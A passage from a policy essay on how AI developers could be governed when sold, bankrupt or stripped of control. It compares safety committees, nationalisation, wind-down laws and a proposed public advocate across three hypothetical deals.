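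Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, could keep a list of candidates on its website. Investors often control start-up boards, so they would be choosing their own watchdogs from a list kept by their own trade body. It would be better for a university or a public agency to keep the list.

The legal obstacle is that each state writes its own corporate law. If Delaware adopted the rule, a founder could incorporate in Nevada, as xAI did. Delaware would not want to lose that business, so it has little reason to go first. Congress or the stock exchanges could impose a national rule, but an exchange's rule would not apply to private companies.

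### Nationalising a failed lab

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders would go much further. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors decide that neither will ever earn a worthwhile return. They say the leading models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, while free competitors follow close behind. One part of each company would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the other would run the computers as a public utility.

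Taxpayers would fund this. Schneier and Sanders point out that Congress already manages about $200 billion of research and development, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs. They would give executives and investors no golden parachute and bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service. Many researchers would probably leave, which matters a lot if the aim is to keep people who know how to run a dangerous model safely.

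Schneier and Sanders don't name a statute, a price or the point at which the markets have "rejected" a company. Three months after they wrote, investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares. Timing affects the cost, because the US Constitution requires fair compensation for property that the government takes. If OpenAI lost half of its $1.25 trillion valuation, buying it would still cost about $625 billion, or three times the research budget they mention. The president couldn't simply seize it either, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman needed authority from Congress to take over the steel mills.

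Others would have the government buy less. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) opposes any bailout of AI companies and thinks any financial relief should bring the public something in return, such as shares. Ramzanali would also turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, meaning computing power that a public body rents out. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash*, Congress could authorise agencies to buy the machines from insolvent owners. Machines are easier to value than a whole company, and buying them is easier to defend in court than a takeover, but it doesn't settle who gets the model weights.

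Public ownership would also make politicians the people to lobby. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the US government imposed export controls in June 2026 that led Anthropic to take models offline. Amazon, a supplier and large shareholder of Anthropic, had taken its concerns to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, said that things felt "very ad hoc". The government can therefore already block some uses of a model, but users have no access to cabinet members comparable to Amazon's.

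### Wind-down plans

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", setting out how they could be closed or restructured quickly and without chaos. The largest banks file a plan every other year, with a public part and a confidential part (Federal Reserve, *Resolution Plans*). Regulators can reject a poor plan and impose tougher requirements on the bank. However, under the Act, a plan does not bind a bankruptcy court, and outsiders have no right to sue over one.

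An AI developer's plan could name the people needed to run its models safely, set aside money to pay them during a sale, and explain how to guard the weights and keep the service going for hospitals. It should also say where the company would file for bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis notes that federal courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company may keep a non-exclusive licence that it has no right to transfer, so the choice of court could determine whether the model still works.

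Existing law doesn't require any of this. Dodd-Frank covers large bank holding companies and any other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises. There are currently no companies in the second group, according to a speech from the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks. An AI developer is not a financial company, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

The closest published proposal comes from the think tank New Consensus. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* would work as follows:

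1. A council of agency heads designates technology companies whose failure would do wide damage, judging them by size, by how closely others depend on them and by how hard they are to replace.
2. Each designated company keeps technical documentation, deposits its code with a third party and prepares to become a public body if it fails.
3. If it is failing or likely to, a new federal corporation takes over, removes the managers, keeps the service running and freezes the weights, code and data.
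4. Shareholders lose everything. The company becomes a public research institute, with scientists, civil society, government and staff on its board.

Industry would pay through a tax on advanced chips and large training runs, and through premiums that are higher for riskier companies. The new institute could not carry out mass layoffs, and a trust with a duty to users would hold users' data. This proposal gives affected parties more formal power than any of the others, but only after the company has failed.

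New Consensus proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act, a wartime-style law on allocating scarce resources, to transfer a failing company's technology to the new corporation. Courts might not accept that the Act allows a permanent transfer. The proposal's price formula counts only equipment, at its current resale value, and intellectual property that has already earned revenue. A powerful unreleased model would add nothing to the price, though it might be the company's most valuable and most dangerous asset.

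Zhang (2026) points out that banks, lawyers and regulators spent some 15 years on living wills and a special procedure for liquidating giant firms, yet nobody seemed to use either in the panic of March 2023 that began at Silicon Valley Bank. New Consensus responds by citing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has closed more than 500 banks since 2008, usually over a weekend. The FDIC has money, legal authority and experienced staff. An AI developer's plan would probably go unread unless a similar agency were ready to carry it out.

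Any such law also has to say which companies it covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a test based on a company's annual spending on AI research rather than the computing power used to train a particular model. It uses o1-mini to show how quickly computing-power tests go out of date. This small OpenAI model beat many larger ones at maths and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a 2024 Californian bill. The paper estimates that five to ten American companies build frontier systems. It doesn't propose wind-down plans, but its spending test would suit them.

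### The missing public advocate

There is no published proposal for a publicly funded advocate or a safety ombudsman to take part when an AI developer is sold. One of the nearest ideas comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a regulator to license frontier developers and be funded by their fees, as the US Food and Drug Administration partly is. The regulator would decide who may build advanced AI, which might include a buyer, but it would not represent anyone in the sale. Another is the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, which instead covers safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*.

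Defence offers a useful comparison. *Bankruptcy as a National Security Risk* (Wu, 2026) describes how private equity firms bought more than 1,500 defence contractors between 2000 and 2022, typically with borrowed money. When a contractor fails, the bankruptcy court's job is to rescue the business and repay its debts, while national security law is meant to keep supplies secure. Congress designed the two systems separately. Wu wants government officials to review such buyouts before they happen, but does not propose a representative in court. Reviewing buyouts in advance is the right timing, since the new debt creates the danger years before any judge sees it.

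An advocate for AI deals would have to be invented, and existing institutions supply most of the parts. Suppose that Congress created a small office with these features:

- **Trigger:** a large developer proposes to sell itself or its weights, change who controls it, or license its technology to a company that is hiring much of its staff.
- **Powers:** the office gets the documents in confidence, has 30 days to report, and can speak to the board, the state or the judge. It can't veto a deal.
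- **Money:** all large developers pay a yearly levy set by law, so the office does not depend on the parties to any one deal.

This proposal would avoid two problems with the privacy ombudsman, whose role covers only personal data and whose fees reduce what creditors get. It would also pay its experts up front, unlike California's intervenor compensation. The main legal obstacle is standing. A federal court normally hears an appeal only from someone harmed by the decision, and an official who simply objects to it may not qualify, as California found in the 23andMe case.

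### Hypothetical deal A: two bidders for the weights

Suppose the bankrupt developer in the earlier worked example attracts two American bidders. One offers $6 billion and will keep the safety staff. The other offers $7 billion and will dismiss them. Suppliers and injured people would get 17.4 cents on the dollar from the lower bid and 22 cents from the higher one.

| | Who is notified | Who investigates | Who pays | Who is heard | Who can block |
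|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Creditors, shareholders, the US Trustee | Creditors' committee, perhaps an examiner | The estate | Creditors and states | The judge |
| Safety committee | Its three directors as well | The committee | The estate | The committee, by the board | No one new |
| Nationalisation | Congress | The government | Taxpayers | Whoever Congress invites | The government, by buying |
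| New Consensus plan | The federal corporation | The corporation | Industry levies | The public board, later | The corporation, before any auction |
| Invented advocate | The advocate as well | The advocate | Industry levy | The advocate, in court | The judge |

Under present law, the creditors' committee would support the $7 billion bid. A privacy ombudsman might look at the chat logs, and state attorneys general could raise consumer protection concerns. The safety staff could object as creditors if the company owed them wages, but losing their jobs would not give the judge a strong reason to reject the bid. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases on security grounds, would have no role because both bidders are American.

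A statutory safety committee could tell the board to take the lower bid, but the directors of a bankrupt company have to protect the creditors, and giving up $1 billion would be hard to defend. The committee would do better to act earlier, when the company writes the bidding rules. It could require every bidder to fund the safety team for two years. If that cost $50 million a year and the higher bidder cut its offer by the full $100 million, a creditor with a $1 million claim would lose about $4,600, compared with $46,000 if the judge chose the lower bid.

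The hypothetical advocate could ask the judge for the same condition, even if the board did not want it. Either way, somebody would have to check that the buyer kept the team. Bankruptcy courts tend to lose interest once a sale has closed, so the condition should name a person who can enforce it.

New Consensus would cancel the auction. That would be best for the safety staff, who would keep their jobs, but might be worst for the people the developer had injured. Suppose the price formula valued the equipment and proven technology at $3.5 billion. After $2.2 billion for secured lenders and costs, $1.3 billion would be left for unsecured creditors, or 6 cents on the dollar. New Consensus accepts that unsecured creditors should take a significant loss because it is thinking of investors who gambled on a bubble, but the injured people would share that loss without having gambled. The industry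 fund could make up the difference, and would need to add $2.5 billion to match the careful bidder's $6 billion.

Nationalisation through a special act of Congress would probably come too late, because a developer that is losing money can't wait for a long debate.

An advocate appointed on the day of the filing could work alongside the auction and add little delay, while a later appointment would lead to a month of losses. The larger risk in this deal is a leak, since both bidders, the creditors' engineers and the advocate would want to examine the model. They could test it on the estate's computers without taking a copy. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a developer whose weights leak can no longer shut down the systems that others build with them.

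For the same reason, public ownership might be less safe than it appears. New Consensus would give academic and non-profit researchers access to the weights under strict safety rules, and Schneier and Sanders want public models to be open. If "open" meant that anyone could download the weights, the government would have removed the safeguards more thoroughly than the $7 billion bidder. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports the argument of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a developer can't revoke access or update safeguards after releasing weights. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, because no single company then controls the technology. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competition.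 A bidder that sells closed models could similarly use an advocate by feeding it complaints about a rival that plans to publish the weights.

### Hypothetical deal B: a company emptied by licence

Suppose a developer with 150 staff, a popular chatbot and several lawsuits from injured users accepts $2 billion for a non-exclusive licence. The buyer hires 110 people, including the founders and the entire safety team. The board pays $1.9 billion to shareholders. The company keeps $100 million, 40 staff, the chatbot and the lawsuits.

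| | Who is notified | Who investigates | Who pays | Who is heard | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Perhaps only the board | No one, unless a regulator is curious | The regulator | The directors | The board |
| Safety committee | Its three directors | The committee | The developer | The committee, by the board | The board |
| Nationalisation | No one | No one | No one | No one | No one |
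| New Consensus plan | No one until the company is failing | The corporation, afterwards | Industry levies | The public board, afterwards | No one in time |
| Invented advocate | The advocate | The advocate | Industry levy | The advocate, by the board | The board |

Delaware law probably gives shareholders no vote on this deal, and US merger law generally doesn't require companies to report a non-exclusive licence. Regulators can still look into such a deal. In 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, together with a licence, was a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds and did not have to consider who would look after Inflection's users.

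The injured users have the most to lose. If they later won $400 million and the company had spent its remaining $100 million, they would have to wait for a bankruptcy and hope the estate could reclaim some of the shareholders' payout. To do that, the estate would have to show, among other things, that the payout left the company insolvent or with too little money to carry on.

Here Fan and Nguyen's committee would be more useful than in the bankruptcy, because its members would see the deal before it closed and the company would have money for precautions. They could recommend holding back $200 million, a tenth of the fee, for two years to cover claims and pay engineers to maintain the safeguards. Shareholders would get whatever was left. But they or their representatives would probably hold most of the other board seats.

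Schneier and Sanders's plan would not apply, because a buyer has just paid $2 billion and the market has not rejected the technology. New Consensus might never have designated a company of this size, and would not step in until it was failing. By then the public would be taking over a model without most of the people who understood it, so the technical documents and stored code that New Consensus wants companies to keep would be more useful here than in the first deal.

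Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test has a similar gap if lawmakers count only the current year's spending. A developer that spent $600 million on research last year might spend $20 million after its researchers leave, and no longer be covered by the rules just when its users need them. The test should use the highest annual spending of the past few years.

The invented advocate would be the only outsider with a right to know about the deal, and only because its trigger covers hiring as well as sales. If the rule applied when a licensee hired a quarter of the technical staff, some buyers would hire 24 per cent and recruit the rest the following year. Wu describes the opposite loophole in defence, where the law restricts the transfer of government contracts but a buyer can acquire the whole contractor.

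Like a Dutch works council, the advocate could delay the licence but not the researchers' departure, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a rival. If the advocate pushed too hard, the injured users could therefore lose the licence fee. This is a reason for a short review that mainly aims to keep enough of the fee in the company. Leaks are a smaller concern because the buyer is getting the technology anyway, though a licence that includes the weights creates a second copy of them. The few companies that do these deals are among the richest in the world, so the head of the advocate's office should have to wait some years before working for one.

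### Hypothetical deal C: a charity gives up control

Suppose a non-profit owns 26 per cent of a developer worth $1 trillion, plus special shares that let it appoint the directors. Investors offer the non-profit $15 billion to give up the special shares. It has agreed to the same terms as OpenAI's non-profit, so it must give the state 21 days' notice and pay for the state's experts. Most of the non-profit's directors also sit on the developer's board.

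| | Who is notified | Who investigates | Who pays | Who is heard | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | The attorney general | The state's experts | The charity | The attorney general | The charity's board, or a court |
| Safety committee | Its three directors as well | The committee | The developer | The committee, by the developer's board | No one new |
| Nationalisation | No one new | No one new | No one new | No one new | No one new |
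| New Consensus plan | No one new | No one new | No one new | No one new | No one new |
| Invented advocate | The advocate as well | The advocate | Industry levy | The advocate, and the public at a meeting | No one new, unless it can sue |

Suppose investors value the developer 6 per cent more without the charity's control, a gain of $60 billion. The charity's 26 per cent stake would rise by $15.6 billion, so with the $15 billion payment it would be $30.6 billion richer. A director could honestly call this the largest gift in the charity's history. But the estimate leaves out what the public loses if the developer later releases something the charity would have stopped, which no investment bank can reliably price.

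The attorney general would have 21 days to hire experts, test those numbers and decide whether to sue. The best tactic would be to insist that the notice is incomplete until it includes a valuation and an account of the directors' conflicts, which would delay the start of the 21 days. Users and employees would receive no notice.

Fan and Nguyen's proposed law would keep the safety committee in place after the deal, because it would require one whoever held the control shares. A committee that exists only because a charity insists on it lacks that protection. The new owners would choose the members, though, and the committee could still only give advice. The proposals for failed companies would not apply, since this developer is thriving. Schneier and Sanders mention returning OpenAI to its non-profit roots as one alternative if the market turns against it, but by then this charity would have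 sold the shares that made its control possible.

The advocate's 30-day period is longer than the state's 21-day period, so the law would have to pause the state's period until the advocate had reported. The law could also let the advocate sue if the attorney general declined to. States control who can enforce a charity's purpose, so this power would need a state law as well as a federal one, and the advocate would have to sue in a state court.

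Delay does little harm here compared with the other two deals. A developer worth $1 trillion can survive two more months with its present owners, even if it misses a good moment to sell shares. Few secrets are at stake, since the argument is about price, control and the directors' loyalties, and nobody needs to see the weights. The advocate could therefore hold its meeting in public and publish most of its report.

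Capture is the greatest danger in this deal. An attorney general may care about local jobs, and a developer can threaten to move its headquarters. Most of the charity's directors would be negotiating partly with themselves. An advocate funded by a national levy would depend less on either group, but developers would still lobby Congress over the size of the levy and who is in charge. Giving that person a fixed term and setting the budget several years in advance would make such lobbying harder.
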